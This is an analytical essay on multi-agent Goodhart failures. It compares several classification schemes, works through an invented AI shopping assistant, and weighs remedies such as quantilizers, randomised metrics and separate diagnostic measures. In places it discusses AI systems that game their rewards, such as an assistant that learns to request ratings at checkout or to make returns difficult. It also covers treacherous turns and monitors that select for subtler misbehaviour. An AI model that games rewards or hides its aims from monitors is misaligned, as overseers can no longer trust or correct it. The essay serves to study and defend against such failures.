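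One way to keep the distinction is to ask whether the regulator could withdraw the reward and still select. The charity could, since it can stop paying and still publish a list of those who passed, but the college can't admit people without giving them a place. Arena is like the college, because it can't rank AI models without making the top one more attractive to customers.

This test does not work for reinforcement learning. The training algorithm selects behaviour that scores well and, in the same step, makes the system more likely to repeat it, so nobody could remove the reward and leave the selection in place. Evolution, which Manheim and Garrabrant mention in a footnote as a form of selection pressure, also does both, since the states selected in one generation give rise to the next. For a model in training, exploitation without a reward is therefore hard to tell apart from the cobra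 effect.

Manheim has also reclassified one of his own examples, the Campbell's law model, in which an agent narrows the options before the regulator chooses. His post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* lists it under goal co-option, but his 2019 paper lists it under adversarial optimisation, the paper's other name for adversarial misalignment. The equations are nearly the same, but the definition of co-option has changed. The post's definition includes manipulating any variable that the victim's model leaves out, while the paper's requires the opponent to control a system that the victim "runs on, or relies on".

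This does little to settle how to classify the recruitment agency from the earlier example. The agency's choice of whom to drop is a variable missing from the employer's model, so it counts as co-option under the post's definition. The agency has no access to the employer's computers, which supports the paper's new classification. But the employer *relies on* the shortlist, and the agency controls it, so one could argue for co-option under the paper's definition too. The agency also hides suitable candidates from the employer, which sounds like input filtering.

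Filtering, at least, can be separated out. If the employer could still hire the dropped candidates but doesn't know about them, the agency has hidden evidence. If those candidates can reach the employer only through the agency, it has removed options. Limiting co-option to cases where the opponent changes something inside the victim's decision process, such as its reward, data or output, would help distinguish it from adversarial optimisation. The agency's filtering would then count as adversarial optimisation.

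Cobra effects raise a different problem, because the two papers classify them at different levels. The joint paper makes them one of the two main branches of adversarial Goodhart, whereas Manheim's 2019 paper has no separate class for incentives and treats them as something that can cause or worsen the five failures.

The Hanoi bounty supports the later view. A tail cut from a live rat is false evidence of a dead one, so it fits spoofing. A tail from a dead rat smuggled in from the countryside is real evidence, but submitting it exploits the authorities' assumption that every tail comes from a city rat, so it fits adversarial misalignment. Because one incentive produced both, it is more natural to record the incentive separately than to give it its own class. Manheim similarly treats speed as a contributing factor rather than a sixth class. He cites Anders Sandberg's point that differences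 in speed between agents can make exploitation worse, because old, slow systems remain in use while others discover new ways to attack them.

### From "not sure" to "conceptually complete"

Manheim intended the list in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* to be exhaustive but wasn't sure it was. He said it might miss failures involving three or more parties, though he could not find any. He makes a stronger claim in the published paper, where he calls the list "conceptually complete, but limited in at least three ways". He gives no proof of completeness.

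The examples mostly involve two parties, or several agents that are individually benign, and leave out coordinated groups and agents that manipulate others indirectly. Manheim suggests that more agents may call for "more specific classes of failure", but these could be subdivisions of the five subtypes, in which case the list could still be complete.

He also leaves out factors that compound a failure, such as a system checking its metric against data it helped to produce. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police send 60% of their patrols to one because it has 60% of the recorded crime. If officers record crime in proportion to patrols, the next year's figures will again be 60% and 40%, and the prediction will look correct. Manheim takes this example from Cathy O'Neil and considers it only indirectly related to overoptimisation or interaction. But the two booksellers on Amazon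 had much the same problem, since each program based its price on a rival's price that already reflected its own, and Manheim includes that case under accidental steering.

The list also excludes failures that do not directly involve overoptimising a metric, such as biases a system picks up from its training data. This remaining limit is the most awkward because, taken strictly, it would also exclude the paper's own Model 2.1, the bidding contest, unless one adds a metric that can diverge from the goal.

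Turning the list into a series of questions brings us closer to proving that it is complete. The first question is whether another agent exploited the victim deliberately. If so, it must have worked through the outside world, the victim's evidence or the victim's own system, which correspond to Manheim's last three modes. If not, the second question is whether the agents pushed a system somewhere that at least one of them did not foresee. If they did, the failure is accidental steering. Otherwise it is coordination failure, provided that the agents' goals are "potentially compatible".

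That last condition has to be read broadly. Suppose two firms each spend £4,000 on lobbying for a contract worth £10,000, and each has an even chance of winning. Only one can get the contract, so in one sense their goals conflict. But each has an expected gain of £1,000, which would rise to £5,000 if they tossed a coin for the contract instead of lobbying. If "potentially compatible" means that some outcome would be better for both, the firms belong under coordination failure, and only agents with strictly opposed interests are excluded. The list is then plausibly complete for two parties, but partly because its classes are so broad that the recruitment agency fits into three of them. *Embedded Agency* describes the original scheme more cautiously, as "(at least)" four mechanisms.

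### Separating intent from mechanism

Kai Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) removes adversarial Goodhart from the list of mechanisms because an adversary can use any of the others. Manheim and Garrabrant had made much the same point without changing the categories. Fronsdal keeps the regressional and extremal mechanisms and divides the causal one into tampering, where the agent changes the causal structure, and generalisation, where something outside the agent changes it. Fronsdal separately classifies the effect as naive, if the agent honestly pursues the proxy, or adversarial, if the agent exploits the proxy for another goal.

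Fronsdal measures agreement between two objectives by the cosine of the angle between the directions in which each rises fastest. A value of 1 means that the quickest way to improve the proxy is also the quickest way to improve the goal, 0 means that it has no effect on the goal, and a negative value means that it makes the goal worse. Suppose an hour of drilling and an hour of teaching each add one point to a pupil's test score, but only teaching adds a point of knowledge. With drilling as the first coordinate and teaching as the second, the direction is (1, 1) for the score and (0, 1) for knowledge, and the cosine is about 0.71. If an hour of drilling also destroys two points of knowledge, the knowledge direction becomes (−2, 1) and the cosine is about −0.32. Any value below 1 is regressional Goodhart, and a negative value over some stretch of optimisation is extremal Goodhart.

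Fronsdal illustrated the extremal mechanism by training a small neural network on ten noisy data points, with no other agent involved. The network's error on new data fell for the first ten passes through the training set, then began to rise as the angle between the two directions passed 90 degrees.

Fronsdal counts an effect as adversarial only if pursuing the agent's goal works against the regulator's, so the cosine between the two goals must be negative. This is too strict for Manheim and Garrabrant's own toy model. In the hiring example, having taken the agency's course is unrelated to ability, so the cosine is 0, yet the agency exploits the employer's rule for its own ends. Fronsdal also leaves open whether anyone can reliably tell naive from adversarial effects. The same difficulty arises with a model that learned to cheat in training.

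Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis and crediting the ideas to Justin, goes further and traces every Goodhart failure to a mistake about cause and effect. A person can be wrong about which variables influence which (structure), the form of that influence (function), or the distribution of the random parts (randomness). Each mistake can arise because the person learned the wrong thing, the world changed afterwards, or the person's own intervention changed it. He calls adversarial Goodhart "just a special case" of the world changing afterwards.

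This takes Manheim's reduction to its conclusion but leaves out why the adversary acts. In Garrabrant's account, the adversary acts *because* the regulator optimises the metric, so the regulator's intervention has caused the change. The case therefore fits Mateusz's last reason at least as well. The cause of the change also affects how long a correction lasts. An employer that updates its model after a change in the labour market may be right for years, but if a manipulative agency caused the change, the update gives the agency a new rule to exploit.

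### Sorting by goals or by delegation

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market. Hammond and colleagues separately list seven risk factors, including information asymmetries and selection pressures, and say this list is not necessarily exhaustive or free of overlaps.

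They call Manheim's paper the most similar to theirs and find its overoptimisation lens helpful, but say it does not neatly capture every risk factor. They also exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. If Manheim's reduction were true in the strongest sense, this exclusion would leave few risks for them to cover.

Hammond and colleagues' scheme covers collusion, which Manheim's lacks, but it says less about exploitation. They define conflict as an outcome that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else, in a setting where interests partly overlap. In goal poisoning, the victim wants a value to be high and the opponent wants it low, so any improvement for one is a loss for the other, and the result is not conflict in this sense, however badly the victim does. Their scheme could cover goal poisoning only through its risk factors,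 which include deception and security. Manheim looks for harm to an agent by its own standards, while Hammond and colleagues mostly ask whether the whole group could have done better.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, propose using terms from economics instead of new vocabulary. They consider systems in which a supervisor, human or AI, divides a task among agents and combines their answers. If the agents know things that the supervisor cannot easily observe, and their goals differ from the supervisor's, they can exploit a *hidden action*, such as secretly doing poor work, or a *hidden type*, such as pretending to be trustworthy to get the job.

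Their example of hidden action is a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of a find worth $2,000, slacking gives a one-third chance, and otherwise the find is worth $500. With no bonus the miner slacks, and the employer expects $1,000. If a $100 bonus for the large find persuades him to work hard, the employer expects about $1,433 after paying it. In AI, an agent that secretly works against its supervisor now is a case of hidden action, and one that behaves well until it has more power, as in a treacherous turn, is a case of hidden type.

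Rauba and colleagues admit that this distinction is less clear for language models, because it depends on whether something happens before or after a contract, and it is unclear what counts as the contract. They suggest using the model's public release as the dividing point. But a model may act many times before its release and may keep concealing its aims long afterwards.

They also write that hidden information does no harm if agents report truthfully and incentives are fully aligned. Anthropic's hidden-profile tests are evidence against this. The agents in those groups all wanted the better option, but most groups still chose the worse one because agents left out decisive facts or gave them too little weight. The principal-agent scheme describes cobra effects well, since a regulator that pays for results is delegating. It is of little use where nobody has delegated anything, as with the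 Amazon booksellers, or where the opponent is a stranger who posts false reviews.

### One collapse under six schemes

Suppose three groups fish in separate bays, each for its own profit, and no authority regulates them. They don't know that the fish belong to a single stock, which collapses if the total catch exceeds 10 tonnes. Each group takes 4 tonnes, which would be safe if it were the only one fishing, but the total is 12 tonnes and the stock collapses.

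| Scheme | Where the case belongs | A change that would move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | No adversarial subtype, because there is no regulator | An authority that wants to preserve the stock pays by the tonne: cobra effect |
| Manheim | Accidental steering | All the groups foresee the collapse: coordination failure |
| *A Model of Goodhart's Law* | Generalisation, with a naive effect | One group overfishes to ruin the others: adversarial effect |
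| Mateusz | Structure, because each group overlooks the effect of the others' catches | The groups know they share a stock but misjudge its limit: function |
| Hammond and colleagues | Conflict | The groups all want the same outcome: miscoordination |
| Rauba and colleagues | Outside the scheme | The groups work for one company and conceal their catches: hidden action |

Most of these answers are compatible because each depends on a different fact about the case. Manheim's label depends on whether the groups foresee the collapse, while Hammond and colleagues' label depends instead on whether the groups share a goal. A fisheries minister would need both facts to tell whether publishing the total catch would have saved the stock, so neither label alone would be enough.

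## Which distinctions matter for designers, users and other AI systems

The fisheries minister's problem suggests testing any distinction between subtypes by whether it changes what somebody should look for or do. The subtypes depend on whether the regulator created the incentive, whether the agent selects or intervenes, whether it intends the failure, which channel it affects, and whether several agents act together.

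### An invented shopping assistant

In this invented example, an online shop runs an AI assistant that recommends products and completes orders. The assistant's designers train it with a reward of 1 for every completed purchase. Buyers rate each recommendation from one to five stars, and the assistant uses a product's past ratings to decide whether to recommend it again. Sellers use their own AI agents to write listings, set prices and message buyers.

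Over six months, the average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.6, but in a random telephone survey, the share of buyers who would buy the same thing again falls from 80% to 65%.

The designers are a regulator here, and the assistant is their agent. The assistant is also a regulator of the sellers, because its choices affect how much business they get. The buyers see only the ratings.

### Who created the incentive

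Rewarding the assistant for purchases also indirectly rewards it for high ratings, because buyers buy more readily when ratings are high. If the assistant has learned to ask for a rating at the checkout, when buyers are pleased and haven't yet opened the parcel, this is a cobra effect that began with the designers. If sellers have worked out how the assistant ranks products and exploit it, the case is adversarial misalignment.

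The designers could find out which it is by training a second version of the assistant on a different reward, such as purchases that the buyer keeps for 30 days, and assigning buyers to the two versions at random. If the gap between ratings and satisfaction narrows only for the second version, the old reward was at least part of the cause. Switching off the reward would be a poor test, because the model would keep the behavior it had already learned.

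The new reward can also fix the problem. Suppose 50% of the people who read a plain description of a kettle buy it, and 5% of those buyers return it. With a pushy description, 60% of readers buy the kettle and 30% of those buyers return it. If the reward counts all purchases, the pushy description earns 0.60 per reader and the plain one 0.50. If the reward counts only purchases that buyers keep, the plain description earns more, at 0.475 per reader compared with 0.42.

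The assistant could learn to make returns difficult. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends that designers imagine how people would game a metric before adopting it, which he calls "pre-gaming". He warns against then prescribing exactly how the work must be done, because this also rules out good methods that nobody thought of.

The question about incentives therefore matters mainly for working out who can fix the problem. Designers can change the reward they wrote, but they can't stop sellers from wanting sales. A buyer can't do either, but has reason to discount the enthusiasm of an assistant that earns from each purchase.

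### Selection, intervention and the disputed footnote

If the assistant only picks products by their ratings, a kettle rated 4.6 should satisfy buyers as well as kettles with that rating always did. Overall satisfaction can still fall, but only because the assistant now recommends kinds of products whose ratings were never reliable, such as new ones with a handful of perfect scores. If kettles rated 4.6 satisfy buyers less than they did six months ago, somebody has probably changed how products get their ratings.

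A statistical correction is enough in the first case. Suppose products' true average ratings have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual ratings vary around a product's true average with a standard deviation of 1. A kettle with four ratings that average 5.0 has an expected true average of about 4.26. A kettle with 100 ratings that average 4.5 has an expected true average of 4.45, so it is the better choice. This correction is useless against a seller who sends a £5 voucher to everyone who gives five stars, because the extra ratings are not random errors that average out.

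Manheim and Garrabrant nevertheless doubt, in their footnote on the Campbell's law model, that the difference between selecting states and altering causes is critical. The shop example gives some support for their doubt. A seller could get its kettle to the top of the list by having the shop remove the rivals rated above it or by using vouchers to overtake them, and the assistant would recommend the same kettle either way. Both tricks depend on knowing the rule, and the designers could stop both by changing it.

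Causal accounts of gaming start from a different distinction, between gaming and improvement. A seller may also respond to the ratings by fixing a leaking lid. This is as much an intervention as the vouchers are, but Miller and colleagues count it as improvement because it raises satisfaction along with the rating. Selection can't improve a kettle; it can at most find the best one already on sale.

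A shop that treats every response to its rule as an attack also harms honest sellers. Suppose it recommends kettles rated above 4.5, finds that vouchers typically add 0.2, and raises the threshold to 4.7. A seller whose kettle honestly earns 4.6 must now hand out vouchers to be recommended. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* cites research that finds this kind of harm in rules designed to resist gaming, along with unfair outcomes when some people can game the rule more easily than others.

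The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The footnote is about who wins when a regulator selects, and for that purpose it seems right. A designer choosing what to reward needs to know whether the seller's change affects a cause of satisfaction. "Select or intervene" is too coarse a distinction for this, since vouchers and lid repairs fall on the same side. The shop could find out by banning vouchers for a random half of the kettles. If ratings fall in that half and satisfaction does not, the vouchers were gaming the ratings. Without such an experiment, the shop has to assume something about the causes, as *Causal Strategic Classification* says of the whole field.

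### Whether anyone meant it

Suppose twelve sellers' agents each ask the same buyer for a rating every week. Buyers answer three requests a week with some care, but when twelve arrive they tap five stars to clear the screen. This is accidental steering, because none of the sellers intended it. It would be an attack if one hostile seller had sent all twelve requests to make its rivals' ratings meaningless. The shop can respond to both by capping requests at three per buyer per week.

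Some failures happen even when the agents share a goal. Two copies of the assistant might both be trying to keep accurate records, but one records each buyer's rating on delivery and the other records it two weeks later, each overwriting the other's entry. Here too, the shop can start the repair by putting one copy in charge of the record, without first learning either copy's motives.

Intent matters more for how sellers respond to the limit. The twelve innocent sellers will probably comply, while the hostile one may start putting cards in its parcels. Intent also affects whether explaining the problem helps. Sellers who want ratings to stay informative may hold back once they see the total number of requests, but an explanation shows a hostile seller how easily it can spoil the ratings. A shop that doesn't know which kind of seller it has should probably impose the limit first and explain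 afterwards.

A hostile motive makes adaptation more likely, but agents can adapt without wanting to do harm. Anderson argues that adding another language model to watch for bad behaviour won't solve the problem as long as the behaviour still earns a high reward, because training then favours subtler versions of it. A seller's agent that keeps whatever raises its sales could also end up putting cards in parcels without planning to deceive the shop. To predict adaptation, the shop should therefore ask whether the behaviour is still rewarded and whether the agent can observe this, and take little reassurance from the lack of a hostile motive.

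It is hard to assign blame without considering intent. A shop might reasonably warn a seller whose agent drifted into pestering buyers, but expel a seller who planned it. If an AI agent planned it, the shop may be able to tell from its logs what it was trying to do, but still has to decide whether the seller knew or should have known.

### Where the interference happens

Sellers can interfere with the ratings in the outside world, in the evidence that reaches the shop, or inside the shop's own systems. Of the five questions, asking where the interference happened helps an investigator most directly, because each channel leaves traces in a different place.

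A seller might ship its best kettles until it has 50 good ratings and then switch to cheaper ones. Every rating was accurate when the buyer gave it, so checking the reviews for fraud would find nothing. The switch would show up as a difference in satisfaction between early and late buyers of the same product. Giving more weight to recent ratings would be a sensible first fix.

False ratings are input spoofing, and the shop can look for them by matching ratings to confirmed deliveries. A seller who offers unhappy buyers a refund if they leave no rating is filtering the evidence, and to detect this the shop has to ask buyers who didn't leave one. Suppose 250 of 1,000 buyers leave ratings that average 4.6, and a random sample of the other 750 gives an average of 3.4. The average for all buyers is then about 3.7. This gap alone doesn't show that anyone hid evidence, since pleased customers may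 be more likely to leave ratings. A much larger gap for sellers who offer such refunds than for other sellers would be better evidence.

Finally, goal co-option would occur if an intruder changed the stored ratings or the assistant's reward. To detect this, the shop would have to compare its database and code with copies the intruder could not reach. Buyers can't do this, but they or their AI agents can compare the shop's ratings with a source the shop and its sellers don't control.

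### Whether agents act together

Suppose twenty sellers start sending vouchers on the same day. As with the bank's three agents, blocking private messages between the sellers would help only if they had agreed to send the vouchers. Comparing the sellers with one another is now a poor check, whether they agreed or just use the same AI model.

The same problem can arise among buyers. If many of them let an AI agent write their ratings, and the agents run on one model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. For n ratings whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average is only as precise as that of

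n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. With 1,000 ratings and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. The shop could display "1,000 ratings" beside a product and be entirely accurate, but a buyer would be wrong to treat them as the views of 1,000 independent people.

The natural first fix is to use evidence the group doesn't produce, such as the telephone survey. For monitoring an AI, Anderson recommends using a different model from the one being monitored, ideally from a different model family. He says developers usually use a different model but seldom choose one from a different family.

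### Signs and first repairs

The table gives one observation and one repair for each subtype. Each observation suggests its subtype but does not prove it, and a shop with several problems could make more than one of these observations.

| Subtype | What would point to it in the shop | First repair to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial misalignment | Early buyers of a product are satisfied and later ones are not, though all the ratings are genuine | Give recent ratings more weight |
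| Normal cobra effect | The assistant asks for ratings at the checkout, and a version trained on a different reward does so less | Reward purchases that buyers keep, and ask for ratings two weeks after delivery |
| Non-causal cobra effect | Products with a given rating satisfy buyers as well as before, but the assistant recommends more of those with few ratings | Correct each average for the number of ratings |
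| Accidental steering | Ratings become uninformative when the total number of requests is high, though each seller sends few | Limit the total per buyer |
| Coordination failure | Copies of the assistant overwrite each other's records | Put one copy in charge of each record |
| Input spoofing | Ratings have no matching delivery | Accept ratings only for confirmed deliveries |
| Input filtering | Buyers who left no rating are unusually dissatisfied with certain sellers | Survey a random sample of all buyers |
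| Goal co-option | Stored ratings or reward settings differ from a protected copy | Restore the copy and close the intruder's access |
| Coordinated subversion | Several sellers change tactics together and their ratings go wrong in the same direction | Use evidence that none of them controls |

These repairs address only one cause. A designer who doesn't yet know the cause, or who expects agents to find new tricks, may want a more general defence.

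### Choosing at random among good options

One general defence is to optimise less. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed doing this with what she called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, for example the recommendations that experienced shop assistants would make. It ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

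MIRI explains that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of its base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times. Suppose experienced staff recommend a dangerous heater once in every 10,000 recommendations, and each time it causes £1,000 of harm. Their average harm is 10p per recommendation. A 0.1-quantilizer based on their recommendations would recommend the heater at most once in 1,000 times, so its average harm would be at most £1. If the heater is the best-selling product, an assistant that maximises sales will recommend it every time, for an average harm of £1,000.

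Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the guarantee precise. Let U be the reward that the designers wrote down and k the average hidden loss, which U leaves out, when the system follows the base distribution. If U never underestimates an action's true value, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

(average U over the top fraction q) − k/q.

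Suppose k is 0.02 and the average U is 0.5 for all staff recommendations, 0.8 for the top 10% and 0.9 for the top 2%. The guaranteed performance is then 0.48 with no selection. Selecting from the top 10% (q = 0.1) raises it to 0.6, but selecting from the top 2% (q = 0.02) lowers it to −0.1.

If U can underestimate true value by any amount but overestimate it only up to a limit, either full optimisation or plain imitation offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with flawed rewards: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilizers beat the systems that maximised the flawed reward in all three. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation of the demonstrations with the robot, but the quantilizers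 did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, the only task to which their guarantee applied.

A contributor to the forum discussion *explained simply quantilizers* points out that best-of-n sampling from the base distribution is a simpler way to approximate a quantilizer. Choosing the best of ten samples also makes any action at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the ten.

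Manheim thinks quantilizers can keep a system from exploiting others or from overoptimising by accident, but that they do not protect it against agents that exploit it. The quantilizer guarantee holds for the worst possible hidden cost, which the post *when to use quantilization* describes as adversarial. But the guarantee assumes a fixed base distribution, which an opponent may be able to change.

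Suppose the assistant's base distribution is a catalogue of 100 equally likely kettles, and the assistant picks at random from the ten with the highest ratings. If a seller gets one bad kettle to the top, the assistant will recommend it one time in ten, whereas a maximiser would recommend it every time. If the seller gets ten bad kettles into the top ten, every recommendation will be bad. The tenfold limit still holds, since bad kettles make up 10% of the catalogue and 100% of the recommendations. The shop could keep out new bad kettles by using a fixed list of products that its staff recommended in the past, but this would also shut out every honest new product.

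Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. For example, if some harm requires three unusual choices in a row, and the staff make each of them one time in 100, they cause the harm once in a million attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh at each step could cause it once in 1,000.

Setting a target is a cruder way to limit optimisation. The designers could reward the assistant for reaching 100 kept purchases a day and give it nothing for the 101st. Manheim notes that those who would otherwise fall short are still tempted to cheat. Limits can also turn into targets. Regulators capped duty hours for airline crews, and once airlines had to log the hours, they tried to keep their crews as close to the cap as possible.

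### Four remedies that depend on what agents know

Other defences in Manheim's 2023 paper make the metric harder to game. He discusses them mainly for human institutions such as universities and companies. Each depends on different assumptions about what agents know, and collusion undermines each in a different way.

**Secrecy** works as long as agents don't know the metric. Sellers can't aim at the measure that decides recommendations if they don't know what it is, but Manheim notes that they must still understand the goal, or the reward won't motivate them. He expects secrecy to decay as participants collect rewards and infer the rule, so it suits a measure that the regulator uses once and then replaces, as schools do with exam questions. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, he adds that participants may notice what data the regulator collects, and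 that insiders may be willing to talk.

Sellers' AI agents could infer a rule quickly, especially if they work together. A seller that changes one feature of its listing a day needs 50 days to test 50 features, but 50 sellers that share their results need only one day if each test gives a clear answer.

Under **randomisation**, agents know the possible metrics but not which of them will count. Suppose the shop picks one of four measures at random each month. Working out how to cheat on one measure costs a seller £30 and brings in £100 if that measure counts. If the shop announces the measure in advance, the seller makes £70 by cheating. If the shop picks it after the seller has cheated, cheating on one measure brings in only £25 on average, a loss of £5, and cheating on all four brings in £100 but costs £120.

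If four sellers each work out one trick and share it, each pays £30 and is sure of £100, restoring the £70 profit. Randomisation also makes rewards look arbitrary, and Manheim warns that this can weaken honest effort.

**Diversification** means using several metrics. It can work even if agents know all of them, provided no single trick raises every one. In Manheim's counterexample, a school adds tests in more subjects, but this doesn't stop pupils who cheat on tests. In the shop, a ring of sellers who buy and review each other's kettles could raise purchases, ratings and repeat orders together. A fourth measure would help only if it came from outside the ring, such as a survey of other buyers.

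With **after-the-fact metrics**, the regulator chooses the measure after agents have acted. The shop could look at six months of data, see that checkout ratings had stopped predicting returns, and leave them out. If sellers know beforehand that the shop may do this, they have less reason to game any one measure. This relies on the honesty of whoever chooses, because a seller who can influence that person no longer needs to game any measure. Manheim suggests that the regulator should choose only among measures it has announced, or leave the choice to an uninvolved third party. It could also fix a random procedure in advance. None of this helps much if a group has distorted all the measures equally, because there is then no discrepancy to show which ones to drop. The delay also makes feedback less useful to anyone trying to do better.

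The telephone survey has been useful throughout partly because nobody in the shop earns anything from its results. Manheim recommends using some measures for diagnosis and not for reward, but he also describes how hard it is to keep them that way. For example, researchers in the UK developed and validated a reading check to find six-year-olds at risk of falling behind, but it soon became a way to grade their teachers and schools.
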